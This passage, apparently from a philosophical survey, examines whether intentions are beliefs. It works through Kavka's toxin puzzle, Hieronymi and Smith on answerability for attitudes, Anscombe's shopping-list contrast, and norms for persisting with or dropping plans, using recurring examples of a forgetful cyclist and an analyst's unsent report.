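Marušić and Schwenkler say instead that the cyclist has a partial intention, which matches a partial belief. (Bratman uses "partial" differently, for a plan whose details are not filled in.) They distinguish three ways an intention can be partial. Annie's intention to go to a party is *weak* if she is open to staying at home. Or she may have firmly decided to go if Marko comes along, which puts a *restrictive condition* on what she intends. Or she may have firmly decided to go but know that an explosion near the house would make it impossible, so that the absence of an explosion is a *precondition* of her doing what she intends.

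They put the cyclist in the last group. He is not wavering, and he hasn't decided to skip the shop under certain conditions. But he can stop only if his memory and attention don't fail him, and these are not wholly under his control. So he intends to stop provided he doesn't lapse, and believes he will stop provided he doesn't lapse. Similarly, the free-throw shooter intends to hit the shot provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly.

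This seems right as an account of what the cyclist expects, but less convincing as an account of what he intends. If he absent-mindedly rides past the shop, the condition was not met, so his belief that he would stop if he didn't lapse was not false. Yet he has failed to do what he set out to do, and will be annoyed with himself. The condition may also leave the belief with little content, just as someone who says that his shot will go in unless he shoots it wrongly has told us very little about the shot.

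Marušić and Schwenkler point to Petra's behaviour for support. If she is worried about an airline strike, she won't say flatly that she will fly to Paris, and she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel. But non-cognitivists expect the same behaviour, because they think she has an ordinary intention to fly and is sensibly cautious about whether she will manage to.

Richard Holton also speaks of partial intentions and partial beliefs, though he is officially a non-cognitivist. He holds that a person can coordinate with others on the basis of a partial belief in success. His view therefore allows for doubt in planning without treating every doubtful plan as conditional. Alonso objects that Holton doesn't say enough about how anyone plans on the basis of a partial belief.

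Kieran Setiya suggests a more modest connection between intention and belief, in which forming an intention to do something makes people more confident that they will do it than they would otherwise be. Before lunch the cyclist might have given himself a 5% chance of visiting the shop that day. Once he has decided to go, he might give himself 60%, though he still doesn't believe outright that he will stop.

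Setiya's suggestion fits the cyclist well, but it defends only a weaker form of cognitivism. Even Davidson accepted that someone who intends to do something must give it a probability above zero, though he took this to be a precondition of the intention and not part of it. To count as a form of cognitivism, Setiya's suggestion must make the rise in confidence part of intending, not merely something a sensible person would infer from having decided.

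Robert Audi holds the stricter view that to intend to do something, one must believe that one is more likely than not to do it. Brunero illustrates this with the career free-throw records of three basketball players. Shaquille O'Neal made 53% of his free throws, Wilt Chamberlain 51% and Ben Wallace 42%. If they knew their records, Audi's view implies that O'Neal and Chamberlain intended to make their shots, while Wallace only hoped to. Brunero finds this odd, because O'Neal and Wallace seem to begin, guide and coordinate their shots in the same way. Similarly, the cyclist would meet Audi's condition if he put his chances at 60% but not if he put them at 40%, although he might have made the same decision at lunch and turned down the same drink in either case.

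### Clark's two answers to one question

Clark, who defends weak cognitivism, accepts that the cyclist fully intends to stop but denies that this refutes cognitivism. Clark relies on Velleman's distinction between reflecting the truth and creating it. Suppose a boxer is asked how long she will last. If she judges from her record that she will go down in the third round, Clark calls her answer *receptive*. If she decides to go down in the third round because a gambler has offered her money to lose, her answer is *directive*.

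The cyclist has a directive answer to the question "Will I stop?", and it is yes. If he were still making up his mind he would have no intention yet. But his receptive answer, based on what he knows about himself, is "I don't know". Clark argues that the directive answer is enough for belief, roughly as follows:

1. To believe something is to represent it as true, in such a way that one is in error if it is not true.
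2. If the cyclist intends to stop, his directive answer to "Will I stop?" is yes.
3. If he then doesn't stop, his answer was wrong, so he was in error about whether he would stop.
4. Therefore, if he intends to stop, he believes that he will.

For Clark, this belief accompanies the intention and is no part of it.

Clark uses the same case against Grice, another weak cognitivist, who holds that someone intends an action only if he infers from his willing it that he will do it. This requirement is meant to exclude cases like that of a child who hopes to be ill on a school day and expects to be because her throat is sore. She doesn't intend to be ill, because she bases her expectation on her sore throat and not on her hopes. But the cyclist doesn't infer that he will stop, because he doesn't think his willingness to stop shows that he will. If he still intends to stop, Grice's condition is too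 strong.

Clark admits that believing a thing in one way while being agnostic about it in another may seem surprising. A more serious worry is that the belief can be very weak. Clark says that directive answers come in degrees of conviction, and compares a weak one to a hunch that a coin will land heads, which is also wrong if the coin lands tails. Clark concedes that we may hesitate to say simply that a person with a weak directive answer *believes* that he will act. So the cyclist may have a "belief" in Clark's sense that neither he nor anyone else should plan on. This makes weak cognitivism hard to refute with cases like the cyclist's, but it also means the view cannot rely on the argument about planning, which required a belief firm enough to build further plans on.

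### A 60% chance of bringing the book

Suppose the cyclist thinks he has a 60% chance of remembering to buy the book, and that only forgetting could stop him. A friend needs the book for a class the next morning. May he tell her to expect it?

That depends on what she would do if he did. Suppose having his copy is worth 10 to her, having no book is worth 0, and going to the library now for an older edition is worth 7 after the trouble of the trip. Relying on him has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6, so she should go to the library. But if he says "I'll bring it tonight", she may reasonably think he is about 95% likely to bring it. Relying on him then seems to be worth 9.5, so she stays at home. He shouldn't tell her to expect the book, because four times in ten she would have none in the morning.

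If the library copy were worth only 4 to her, she would do better to rely on him even at 60%. But she can't work this out unless she knows how reliable his memory is. Brunero credits Holton with observing that telling other people about one's doubts makes it easier to coordinate with them. If the cyclist says "I'm planning to get it, but I may forget", she can go to the library or ring him just before he leaves work. People rarely calculate like this, and Alonso thinks a theory that required them to would be too demanding, but they do know the difference between a friend who will bring a book and one who might.

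The rival theories disagree about what the cyclist intends, but they give him much the same advice about what he may tell her. Marušić and Schwenkler would tell him not to say "I will" without qualification. Clark would let him say "That's the plan", which expresses a directive answer held with little conviction. Bratman can say that the cyclist fully intends to get the book but shouldn't invite her to count on it.

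According to the planning theory, if he intends to buy the book and knows that he tends to forget, he also has a reason to tie a note to his handlebars. If he knows that a note is the only thing that will work, he can't rationally keep his plan without intending to write one. So he should treat the 40% chance of forgetting as a problem to solve as well as a fact to report to his friend.

### From consistent beliefs to coherent plans

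Some cognitivists claim their view can explain why plans have to be consistent and coherent. Suppose the cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop and also intends to ride home without stopping. If intending involves believing that one will act, he believes both that he will stop and that he won't, and his intentions are irrational because these beliefs contradict each other.

Means-end coherence takes more steps. It is the requirement not to intend an end, believe that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, and yet not intend that means. Suppose the cyclist violates it. Combining the derivation that Brunero sets out with an assumption he finds in R. Jay Wallace, the argument runs:

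1. The cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop.
2. So he believes that he will stop. (This is the cognitivist premise.)
3. He believes that he will stop only if he intends to turn left into Bookstore Lane.
4. He does not intend to turn left.
5. He knows his own mind, so he believes that he does not intend to turn left.
6. His beliefs in lines 2, 3 and 5 can't all be true, so he is irrational.

Without line 5, he still goes wrong, because lines 2 and 3 directly imply that he intends to turn left, and he fails to believe it.

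Bratman objects that the cyclist can make his beliefs consistent without completing his plan, by coming to believe, wrongly, that he intends to turn left. Perhaps he has a vague impression that he settled on the route at lunch, when he never did. He would still lack an intention that he regards as necessary for getting to the shop. Setiya has tried to solve this problem by arguing that it is itself irrational to have a false belief about one's intentions in such a case. Bratman and Brunero both argue that the problem remains.

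The gap remains even if line 3 is only that he must *turn left*, not that he must intend to. Consistency then requires him not to believe that he won't turn, and if he draws the obvious conclusion, he will believe that he will. But he might believe this because he expects to follow another cyclist round the corner without thinking, so he can believe that he will take the means without intending to take them. A strong cognitivist can reply that only a belief held for practical reasons is an intention, but consistency requires only that the cyclist's beliefs fit together, whatever his reasons for holding them.

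The derivation also doesn't explain why the forgetful cyclist is just as open to criticism if he doesn't intend to turn left, because line 2 isn't true of him. Wallace therefore starts from a weaker belief that the cyclist does have, that it is *possible* for him to stop. Suppose the cyclist also believes that it is possible for him to stop only if he intends to turn left, and believes that he doesn't intend to turn left. These three beliefs are inconsistent.

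Brunero argues that Wallace has misdescribed the second belief. The cyclist thinks that stopping and not intending to turn are impossible *in combination*, which is consistent with the other two beliefs. Similarly, Hank isn't going to Nashville or anywhere else in Tennessee. He could go to Nashville, and he could go to Tennessee, but he couldn't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee. All of these claims can be true together.

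If the derivation fails, cognitivism loses one of its main attractions, but it may still be true. Marušić and Schwenkler agree with Bratman that requirements on intentions don't follow from requirements on beliefs. They claim only that intentions *are* beliefs. So they can accept that the cyclist who neglects the means to his end makes a practical mistake, but they can't cite an explanation of that mistake as evidence for their theory.

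### What the cyclist tells his friend

If non-cognitivism is right, "I intend to stop at the bookshop" can be wholly true when the cyclist says it, even if he then rides straight home. He has told his friend what he plans, not what will happen. She can ask why he wants to go, whether he means it and how he will get there before the shop closes. If he has no answer to the last question and isn't looking for one, she may doubt that he has a plan at all. But she can't demand evidence that he will succeed merely because he says he *intends* to. If he says "I *will* stop", she can demand it, because he has now made a claim about the evening, whether or not his intention involves a belief.

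The cyclist need not vouch for the book, but if his friend is about to cancel her trip to the library, he ought to tell her that he may forget. Bratman accepts that intentions normally give both those who have them and those who hear about them some support for expecting that people will carry them out, and that this is part of how intentions help people coordinate. A friend who hears "I intend to get the book" will therefore normally conclude that she will probably have it. She doesn't know, as the cyclist does, that his memory makes this a poor inference.

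## A reward for intending to drink a toxin: what an agent can be asked to justify

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but wouldn't threaten your life or have lasting effects. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you would drink the toxin, and you can then change your mind and still keep the money.

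Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, points out that the money should be easy to win, since you would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars and people form intentions to do unpleasant things all the time. But if your plan at midnight is to collect the money without drinking, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. Suppose you resolve to drink after all. You then notice that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't affect which, so you will be better off not drinking either way. You might try to intend tonight and change your mind in the morning, but if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink, and at most you intend to form that intention.

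The contract forbids you from giving yourself some other reason to drink. You can't promise to drink to someone who would never release you, sign away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would get you the money, but would also make you ill. The contract also rules out hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. Kavka's story ends shortly before midnight, with you gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin.

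If intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, Kavka says, you would only have to watch the clock and perform at the right moment. He concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on what the agent values about the action or its consequences. The million dollars gives you an overwhelming reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*. Reasons for acting limit what people can intend, he argues, just as evidence limits what they can believe, however much they would like to believe something else.

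### A good reason that bears on the wrong question

*Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) explains why belief and intention are alike in this way. Suppose your life depends on convincingly testifying that the butler is innocent, but you think he is guilty and you are a terrible liar. You now have an excellent reason to want to believe him innocent, but that reason has no bearing on whether he did it. If you find it convincing, you come to believe only that it would be *good* to believe him innocent.

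For Hieronymi, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Someone who believes that the butler did it has settled the question of whether he did it, and someone who intends to drink the toxin has settled the question of whether to drink it. She calls the reasons that bear on that question *constitutive*. Reasons that show only that the belief or intention would be a good one to have are *extrinsic*. Her argument, applied to the toxin, goes like this:

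1. To treat something as a reason, you must already take it to bear on a particular question.
2. If you find the reason convincing, you settle that question and so form the attitude that answers it.
3. The million dollars bears on whether it would be good to intend to drink, and not on whether to drink.
4. So if you find the money convincing, you will form a desire or a plan to acquire the intention, but not the intention itself.

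A reward for intending doesn't always have this problem. Suppose your boss wants you to intend to finish a job today and cares only about your willingness, not about the job. You can decide to do the job to please her, and so have the intention she wants. If someone in a bar offers you five dollars to intend to down a whiskey, you can decide to down it and win the money. You probably can't win five dollars for intending to jump from a second-storey window, because the money bears on whether to jump but is too weak a reason to do it. In the toxin case, the money far outweighs the illness, but Hieronymi thinks that it doesn't bear on whether to drink, because of the delay. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no further use for the intention.

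John Broome challenges this explanation by replacing the toxin with a glass of water, to be drunk at noon tomorrow. The delay remains, so you should again have no reason to drink, yet it seems that you could win. Hieronymi replies that people can decide to do trivial things on a whim when nothing counts against them. But she is not sure that this is enough. You know tonight that the slightest reason against drinking, or a change of mood, will stop you at noon, and she doubts that whims last that long. If you can win with the water, then having no reason to act doesn't by itself prevent an intention, and it matters that the toxin will also make you ill. Kavka's diagnosis allows for this, since he says that you can't intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act".

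### Answerable for something you can't do at will

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, argues for nearly the opposite of the view that people aren't responsible for their intentions because they can't adopt one whenever it would be useful. She calls an activity voluntary if you can do it by deciding to, for any reason that you think makes it worth doing. You can rearrange the furniture to save space, to please your spouse or to annoy him. Intending is not voluntary in this sense, and she illustrates this with a more ordinary example than the toxin. Suppose a woman is unhappy that her partner doesn't intend to marry her, and cares more about his state of mind than about the legal arrangement. He would happily form the intention to please her, as long as he never had to go through with a wedding. He can't do so on those terms, because he doesn't regard her pleasure at the intention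 as a reason to marry.

An intention is a person's answer to the question of whether to act. This is why he can't adopt it for just any reward, and why other people can fairly ask for his reasons, even if he has none. Anscombe compared this to asking someone how much money he has in his pocket, which is a sensible question even if the answer is "None". Hieronymi adds that a question is out of place only if it rests on a false assumption, as this one would if he had no pockets. The only assumption behind "Why are you going to do that?" is that he has settled whether to do it. The question doesn't apply to a muscle spasm, because he never settled whether to have one.

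We ask a person why she intends to do something, and we expect to hear what she sees in doing it. People are therefore answerable for their intentions in a way they aren't for things in their care. Hieronymi (2009), in *The Will as Reason*, considers a person whose dog misbehaves or whose worn-out brakes fail. Others can blame her for not training the dog or not replacing the brakes, but they can't ask for *her* reasons for what the dog did. If intentions were like brakes, we could ask people only whether they had maintained them properly.

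The toxin case helps to separate these two kinds of responsibility. Suppose the billionaire now lets you take a pill that will leave you with the intention at midnight. If a friend asks why you took the pill, "For a million dollars" is a good answer. It doesn't answer the question of why you are going to drink the toxin, because drinking won't earn you anything. Hieronymi makes the same point about people who could give themselves beliefs instantly, without a pill. However fast the method, making yourself believe or intend something is an action, and it needs different reasons from the resulting attitude. So the prize can justify giving yourself the intention, but only a reason to drink can justify the intention itself.

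### The same demand for beliefs and intentions

Beliefs are not the only attitudes that people can't adopt just to win a prize but can be asked to justify. Hieronymi lists many others, including fear, resentment and gratitude. For example, nobody can resent a colleague just because someone has offered to pay them for it, and anyone who does resent a colleague can be asked why. The similarity Kavka points out between intention and belief therefore isn't enough to show that intentions are beliefs, as cognitivism holds.

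So a non-cognitivist can hold people answerable for their intentions as easily as a cognitivist can. The cyclist who may forget the bookshop has settled whether to stop there, so a friend can ask him why he wants to, even if he doesn't believe that he will. But she may ask for different kinds of reasons for a belief and an intention. If he believes that the shop closes at six, she can ask what shows that it does, whereas if he intends to go there, she can ask what makes going worthwhile. Osborne's *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility* also takes the demand in the case of belief to be for evidence.

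Hieronymi adds that the two kinds of answer have to meet different standards. Like Clark, she holds that an intention can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, but not true or false. A rational person also suspends judgment when the evidence is evenly balanced, but can pick either of two actions when there is equally good reason for each.

A strong cognitivist can accept most of this and still say that intentions are beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler base practical beliefs on the worth of the action, so they get the right result about the toxin. The million dollars would make it useful to believe, at midnight, that you will drink, but it doesn't make drinking worthwhile. They can also explain why evidence that you will drink wouldn't win you the prize. Suppose you learn that the billionaire's guards will pour the toxin down your throat tomorrow whatever you do. You now believe that you will swallow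 it, but you don't intend to, because you don't hold the belief for practical reasons. On this view, asking for evidence and asking what makes an action worthwhile are requests suited to two different kinds of belief.

Strong cognitivists can also explain why a person may pick either option when her reasons are balanced. As Hieronymi reports, Velleman argues that she is free to judge either way because whichever judgment she makes will then become true.

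To give this reply, strong cognitivists must reject Hieronymi's account of belief. She holds that people who believe something are answerable for reasons that they take to show that it is true. Strong cognitivists have to say that this holds only of theoretical beliefs, and that someone can settle what *will* happen by considering what is worth doing. They defend that claim on other grounds, so the toxin case doesn't refute them. But if they are right, your friend can't work out what she can ask you to justify just from knowing that your intention is a belief. She also needs to know that it is a practical belief, and then she will ask you exactly what a non-cognitivist would.

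### From asking for reasons to blaming

Hieronymi thinks that asking someone for her reasons is connected to blaming her, though it is milder. A person's answers to questions about what to do show what she considers important, which is what other people assess when they call her generous or cruel. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, goes further and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her view draws on T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, although she notes that he seems to have changed some of his views since. On her account, people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgments about reasons. For example, you are responsible for your contempt for a neighbour but not for your height, because you could intelligibly be asked to justify only the contempt.

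She is replying to David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility. An attitude is *attributable* to a person if it expresses who he is at a deep level, which may be a coward or a hopeless romantic, for example. He is *answerable* for it if others can assess the reasons he takes to justify it. He is *accountable* if others may sanction him, even if only by expressing resentment, for flouting the basic demands of a relationship.

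Shoemaker separates attributability from answerability with the example of a mother who judges her serial-killer son to be worthless but still cares about him. Her care reveals something about her, but he thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because it doesn't rest on reasons. Smith doubts this, because the mother presumably wouldn't care about her son in this way if she had given him up for adoption at birth and never heard of him again. That suggests she is responding to their history together. Smith admits that she can't prove this, and she doesn't expect examples to settle the matter.

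Smith's other objection is that Shoemaker's first category includes too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much of how someone treats other people, yet most of us don't hold that person responsible for it. If we call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, we take it back. This seems right about how people talk, but it raises a difficulty for Smith. Joe may well judge that hospitals are dangerously dirty, and then his staying away does seem to reflect his judgment about reasons. She calls this a serious concern and only sketches a reply, which is that genuine phobias and similar disorders aren't connected to a person's judgments in the right way.

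Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George misses Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, for their anniversary. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In the other, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Smith thinks that George is answerable in the same sense both times, and that the affairs are simply a much worse failure. Smith changes the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations, to show that Martha's reaction doesn't create a new kind of responsibility. George has done nothing different, so it would be strange if he were now accountable when he was only answerable before.

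That reply works well if accountability depends on how people react, but less well if accountability depends on what they are *entitled* to demand, since Martha can demand fidelity but perhaps can only hope for better flowers. Smith accepts this difference, and describes accountability as answerability where someone has violated a specific obligation to others. So she and Shoemaker disagree less about George than about whether to count accountability as a separate kind of responsibility.

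Both of them can also say the same thing about the toxin. Suppose you manage at midnight to intend to drink it, then leave the vial untouched the next day. Others can ask you why you meant to drink it and why you didn't, but the billionaire has no complaint against you, because he told you in advance that you could change your mind. You don't owe it to anyone to carry out the plan, as you would if you had given somebody your word.

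Osborne agrees with Smith that answerability is the more basic of the two relations, because it makes no sense to hold people to norms if they can't intelligibly be asked for their reasons. This leaves open who has the standing to ask. Smith says that a person is answerable "in principle", meaning that it would make sense to demand a justification from her even if nobody is in a position to do so.

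### When there is no answer to give

If the mother in Shoemaker's case really has no reasons for caring about her son, it is unclear what anyone could want from her by asking why she does. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, argues that she can still be answerable. He starts from Anscombe's remark that a person may accept the question "Why?" as appropriate yet have no answer to it. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" doesn't reject the question, though his reply justifies nothing. He could reject it if he had taken someone's umbrella believing it was his own, because he would not have known that he was stealing.

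Hubbs distinguishes two purposes in asking someone "Why?" One is to find out his reasons, which is pointless if he has none. The other is to call on him to defend what he did or disavow it. What counts as disavowing depends on what there is to disavow. Someone who intends to wreck your couch can give up the intention, and someone who is already wrecking it can stop. The thief can't undo the theft, but he can accept that it was wrong. The mother may be unable to stop caring about her son, but she can admit that her care is unjustified. In saying so, she treats her care, unlike a sneezing fit, as something that can be justified or unjustified.

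A defender of Shoemaker could object that the thief had control over what he did, while no amount of thought will change how the mother feels. Hubbs replies that this begs the question, since Smith and Scanlon set out to explain responsibility for attitudes that don't seem to be under voluntary control. That reply is fair, but another difficulty doesn't depend on control. According to Hieronymi, a person is answerable for an attitude because it embodies her answer to a question. If the mother has thought about whether her son deserves her care and concluded that he doesn't, it is hard to see how the care is still *her* answer. Hubbs can say that the mother holds two conflicting judgments, one of them tacit, but Shoemaker denies that she has the tacit one, and her admission doesn't show that she does.

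Intentions are usually easier to disavow than love is. If the pill has worked and your friend asks, a minute after midnight, why you are going to drink the toxin, you can't offer any reason for drinking it. But you can recognise this and give up the plan. The scanner has already detected your intention, so you will still have the million at ten o'clock.

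## A shopping list that does not match the basket: what is at fault when a plan is not carried out

In an example of Anscombe's, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. But suppose the shopper's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. Anscombe points out that he would hardly correct this by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". His mistake is in what he did, whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him as an order. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in his record, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he corrects it by changing his list.

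The contrast holds only if the mismatch is the only thing wrong. If the man thinks margarine is a kind of butter, he has made a mistake of judgment. If he remembers that he has butter at home, he can cross it off the list and has made no mistake. Anscombe's purest example of what she calls a mistake of performance is someone who says to himself "Now I press button A" and presses button B. He knows which button is which, and there is nothing wrong with what he told himself to do.

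Philosophers usually say that the two lists differ in "direction of fit", because a record is supposed to fit the world and the world is supposed to fit a plan. Frost (2012) thinks this idea is hopeless because it makes practical and theoretical thought look like mirror images. One difference is that a detective who writes "butter" too early has already made a mistake, but a shopper who has "butter" on his list and hasn't reached the dairy counter has not made one yet.

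Anscombe uses the lists to explain practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing intentionally. The detective has to watch the shopper to find out what he is doing. The shopper doesn't, because his own idea of what he is doing helps to make it shopping for butter rather than just walking past the dairy counter. That idea can be faultless even when the action goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear whether Anscombe thought he could still have practical knowledge in that case, which would be knowledge of something that isn't so.

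### A false belief that nobody corrects

Suppose an analyst tells a colleague on Monday, "I will send the report on Friday", and she doesn't send it. If her intention was a belief, the belief was false. People normally give up a belief when they discover it is false and, if they are careful, ask what was wrong with their evidence. But if the analyst notices at four on Friday that she hasn't sent the report, she opens her email to send it rather than revising her belief to fit the facts. Her intention seems to work like the shopper's list rather than the detective's, which is how a belief seems to work.

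Marušić and Schwenkler answer that a judgment can be false even if the mistake lies elsewhere. They note that Anscombe accepts that what a person says in expressing an intention may be "not true", although she puts the fault in the action. Schwenkler also cites Anscombe's remark that people can carry out orders or not, just as statements can be true or false. Anscombe asks whether anything but a habit of speech we could do without stops us from calling an order false when nobody obeys it. If nothing else does, our reluctance to call intentions false shows very little.

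This doesn't yet explain why the analyst acts instead of revising her belief, but strong cognitivists can explain it by her grounds for the belief. The detective learns from seeing the margarine that whatever made him write "butter" misled him, while the analyst learns nothing from noticing the time about whether the report is worth sending. Like the student who meant to fail, she can keep her belief as long as she can still make it true. Non-cognitivists have to say something similar about her intention, since nobody can intend on Saturday to send a report the day before.

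The explanation works, but it doesn't rely on intention being a belief. Suppose that at four o'clock the analyst decides not to send the report. She now correctly believes that she won't send it, just as a shopper with margarine in his basket can make his list match by writing "margarine" on it. She would also have had a true belief if she had sent the report, so truth can't explain why changing her mind is a bad remedy. It is bad because the report was worth sending, and a non-cognitivist can say that too. Strong cognitivism is therefore compatible with Anscombe's contrast but gets no support from it.

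Schwenkler has since made a more ambitious proposal. In the basic case, he thinks, a person who decides to do something thereby makes it true that she is going to do it, so her intention, her belief and her being on course to act are one and the same. He compares failures to carry out an intention to illusions. Some experiences misrepresent the world, but it doesn't follow that none put us in touch with it. Similarly, an unsent report doesn't show that intentions are only ever thoughts that may or may not match what happens. On this view, a practical belief that turns out false fails to do what such beliefs do when all goes well, even if the analyst had excellent reasons for it. But the comparison doesn't distinguish between the different reasons plans can fail.

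### Four ways not to send a report

People often explain why they didn't do something by saying "I was going to, but ...". In Schwenkler's examples, someone was going to buy a Ford but saw that the Chevrolet dealer had a sale, was going to pick up milk but forgot, or was going to drive to the beach but found the bridge closed. "I was going to send the report, but it was sunny and I went to the lake" has the same form but is a much worse excuse.

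Marušić and Schwenkler have a formula, taken from Luca Ferrero, for the conditions that people leave unstated when they say what they will do:

to [PRE P₁, P₂, ...] (φ IF C₁, C₂, ...)

Here φ is the action, the Ps are the preconditions, and the Cs are the restrictive conditions from the example of Annie's party. The analyst's intention might be to [PRE the network is working, she doesn't forget] (send the report on Friday IF the figures are sound).

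Suppose first that the network fails on Friday morning and stays down all day. The analyst made no mistake of performance, because she never had the chance to perform. Her belief that she would send the report *if the network was working* was not false, since that condition was not met, but her statement "I will send the report on Friday" was. Marušić and Schwenkler can explain the difference by saying that people don't mention conditions that everyone takes for granted, and a colleague who accused her of saying something false would be pedantic. But if the company had announced the outage the week before and she hadn't read the message, she would have been wrong on Monday about what was possible, and her colleague could ask why she hadn't checked.

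Now suppose that the network is fine, but she spends Friday on another project and remembers the report only on Saturday. Nothing stopped her, and she never gave up the plan. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines slips as errors in performance in which an agent violates her own governing intention. This clearly fits an analyst who attaches the report and then clicks "save draft" by accident. It fits less clearly if the report never crossed her mind on Friday, since her mistake was then a failure to act. Marušić and Schwenkler would treat her lapse, like the cyclist's, as a failed precondition, no different in kind from the network failure. But her colleague can reasonably ask why she didn't set a reminder, and not why she didn't install a second network. We therefore need more than the formula, which covers only what she believed, to determine what she was responsible for.

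A plan can also be fulfilled after the person forgets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because he forgets about it. He has done what he intended, though not intentionally. Similarly, if the analyst forgets the report and the office software sends it automatically at five, her belief was true and her colleague has no complaint. But she can't take credit for sending it, so a true belief about what she would do isn't enough for carrying out her plan.

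In a third version, she discovers on Thursday that the report counts one region's sales twice, and she decides to hold it back until Monday. Either her intention was always conditional on the figures being sound, in which case she hasn't abandoned it, or she has replaced it with a better one. It may be impossible to say which, but either way she is like the shopper who crosses off butter because he has some at home. Her colleague can ask why she meant to send the report on Friday and why she no longer does, and she has a good answer for both. He can't complain about her decision, though he can complain if she doesn't tell him about the delay.

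Finally, suppose that Friday is hot and some friends are driving to the lake. The analyst goes with them, though she has learned nothing new about the report. Marušić and Schwenkler say that a person who thinks she may give in to temptation has only a weak intention and an equally weak belief. This fits an analyst who knew on Monday that she was easily distracted, but not one who was determined until her friends arrived. Schwenkler argued that Anna's belief that she would end her affair was weak all along, but he distinguished her from people who later change their minds. So strong cognitivists should say that the determined analyst had a strong practical belief and gave it up for bad reasons. That seems right, but it means her mistake was a bad decision on Friday, not a false belief on Monday.

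The table sets out what each of the three accounts can say about the four failures.

| Why the report wasn't sent | Strong cognitivism | Weak cognitivism | Non-cognitivism (planning theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network was down | What she said was false, but her belief assumed a working network. She must answer for any warning she ignored. | She couldn't carry out her intention, and the belief that went with it was false or conditional. She must answer for any warning she ignored. | She had a sound plan and couldn't act on it. She must answer for any precaution she should have taken. |
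| She forgot | Her belief assumed that she wouldn't lapse, and she did. She must answer for not guarding against this. | She didn't act on her intention, and her belief about Friday was false. She must answer for the lapse and for any overconfidence. | She still had the plan but it didn't guide her. She must answer for not setting a reminder. |
| She found an error | She gave up a practical belief for good practical reasons. She must answer for those reasons. | She gave up both the intention and the belief for good reasons. She must answer for those reasons. | She had good reason to reconsider. She must answer for her new plan. |
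| She went to the lake | Her belief was weak, or she gave it up for bad reasons. She must answer for her choice, and for saying "I will" if she knew she might waver. | She gave up her intention for bad reasons, or believed she would act without ever really intending to. She must answer for her choice. | She reopened a settled question without good reason. She must answer for this as well as for her choice. |

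### Is it a mistake to drop a plan?

The planning theorist faults the analyst at the lake both for doing something less worthwhile than sending the report and for reopening a question she had settled. The second charge depends on a *norm of persistence*, a rational pressure to keep an intention unless one has a good reason to reconsider it.

Bratman argues that her decision on Monday did not give her an extra reason to send the report on Friday. Suppose that sending it on Friday is worth 5, and checking it over the weekend and sending it the following Monday is worth 6. She should wait, but she carelessly decides to send it on Friday. If that decision added 2 to the value of sending it on Friday, the total would be 7, and her careless decision would have justified itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument still allows decisions to provide reasons when the action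 would have been rational without them. But Bratman also thinks that treating a decision as one more consideration to weigh understates its role, because someone who has settled a question has normally stopped weighing.

Richard Holton and Bratman both argue that there is pressure to keep intentions even if intentions don't add reasons of this kind. Suppose that all week the analyst values sending the report at 6 and an afternoon at the lake at 4. On Friday at two, with her friends at the door, the lake seems worth 8. By Saturday she values it at 4 again. Holton thinks people make resolutions precisely to deal with such moments. If she reconsiders at two, she will probably conclude that she should go, so she does better not to reconsider. He also distinguishes acting against one's better judgment from weakness of will, which involves giving up a resolution too easily. The analyst may be weak-willed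 even if, by two, she sincerely thinks that going to the lake is best.

Bratman asks how the analyst will see the matter on Saturday. Roughly, his "No-Regret" condition is that it is rational to stick to a plan despite temptation if one would later be glad to have stuck to it and would regret giving it up. The analyst meets this condition, but someone who has already been paid for intending to drink a toxin does not, because if he drank it, he would later wish he hadn't.

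Too much persistence is also dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who resist reconsidering their plans may fail to notice that their moral reasons have changed. If the analyst found the error on Thursday and sent the report anyway because she had already decided to, that would be worse than changing her mind too easily.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, bases commitment on self-trust. He distinguishes committing yourself to others, which you can do insincerely, from committing yourself "to yourself" by choosing or intending, where it is hard to see how you could be insincere. Christine Korsgaard holds that to form an intention you must identify with a principle that you expect will still guide you when the time comes to act. Hinchman rejects this. He thinks you need the point of view of a third, "twice-future" self, who looks back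 on how the self who decided and the self who acted were related.

For the analyst, that is again her point of view on Saturday, but Hinchman asks about self-trust, whereas Bratman asks whether she will have regrets. Hinchman's approach gives a plausible account of when she should change her mind about the report. A hot afternoon gives her no reason to distrust the decision she made on Monday, but finding that the report counts a region twice does, because she made the decision without knowing about the error.

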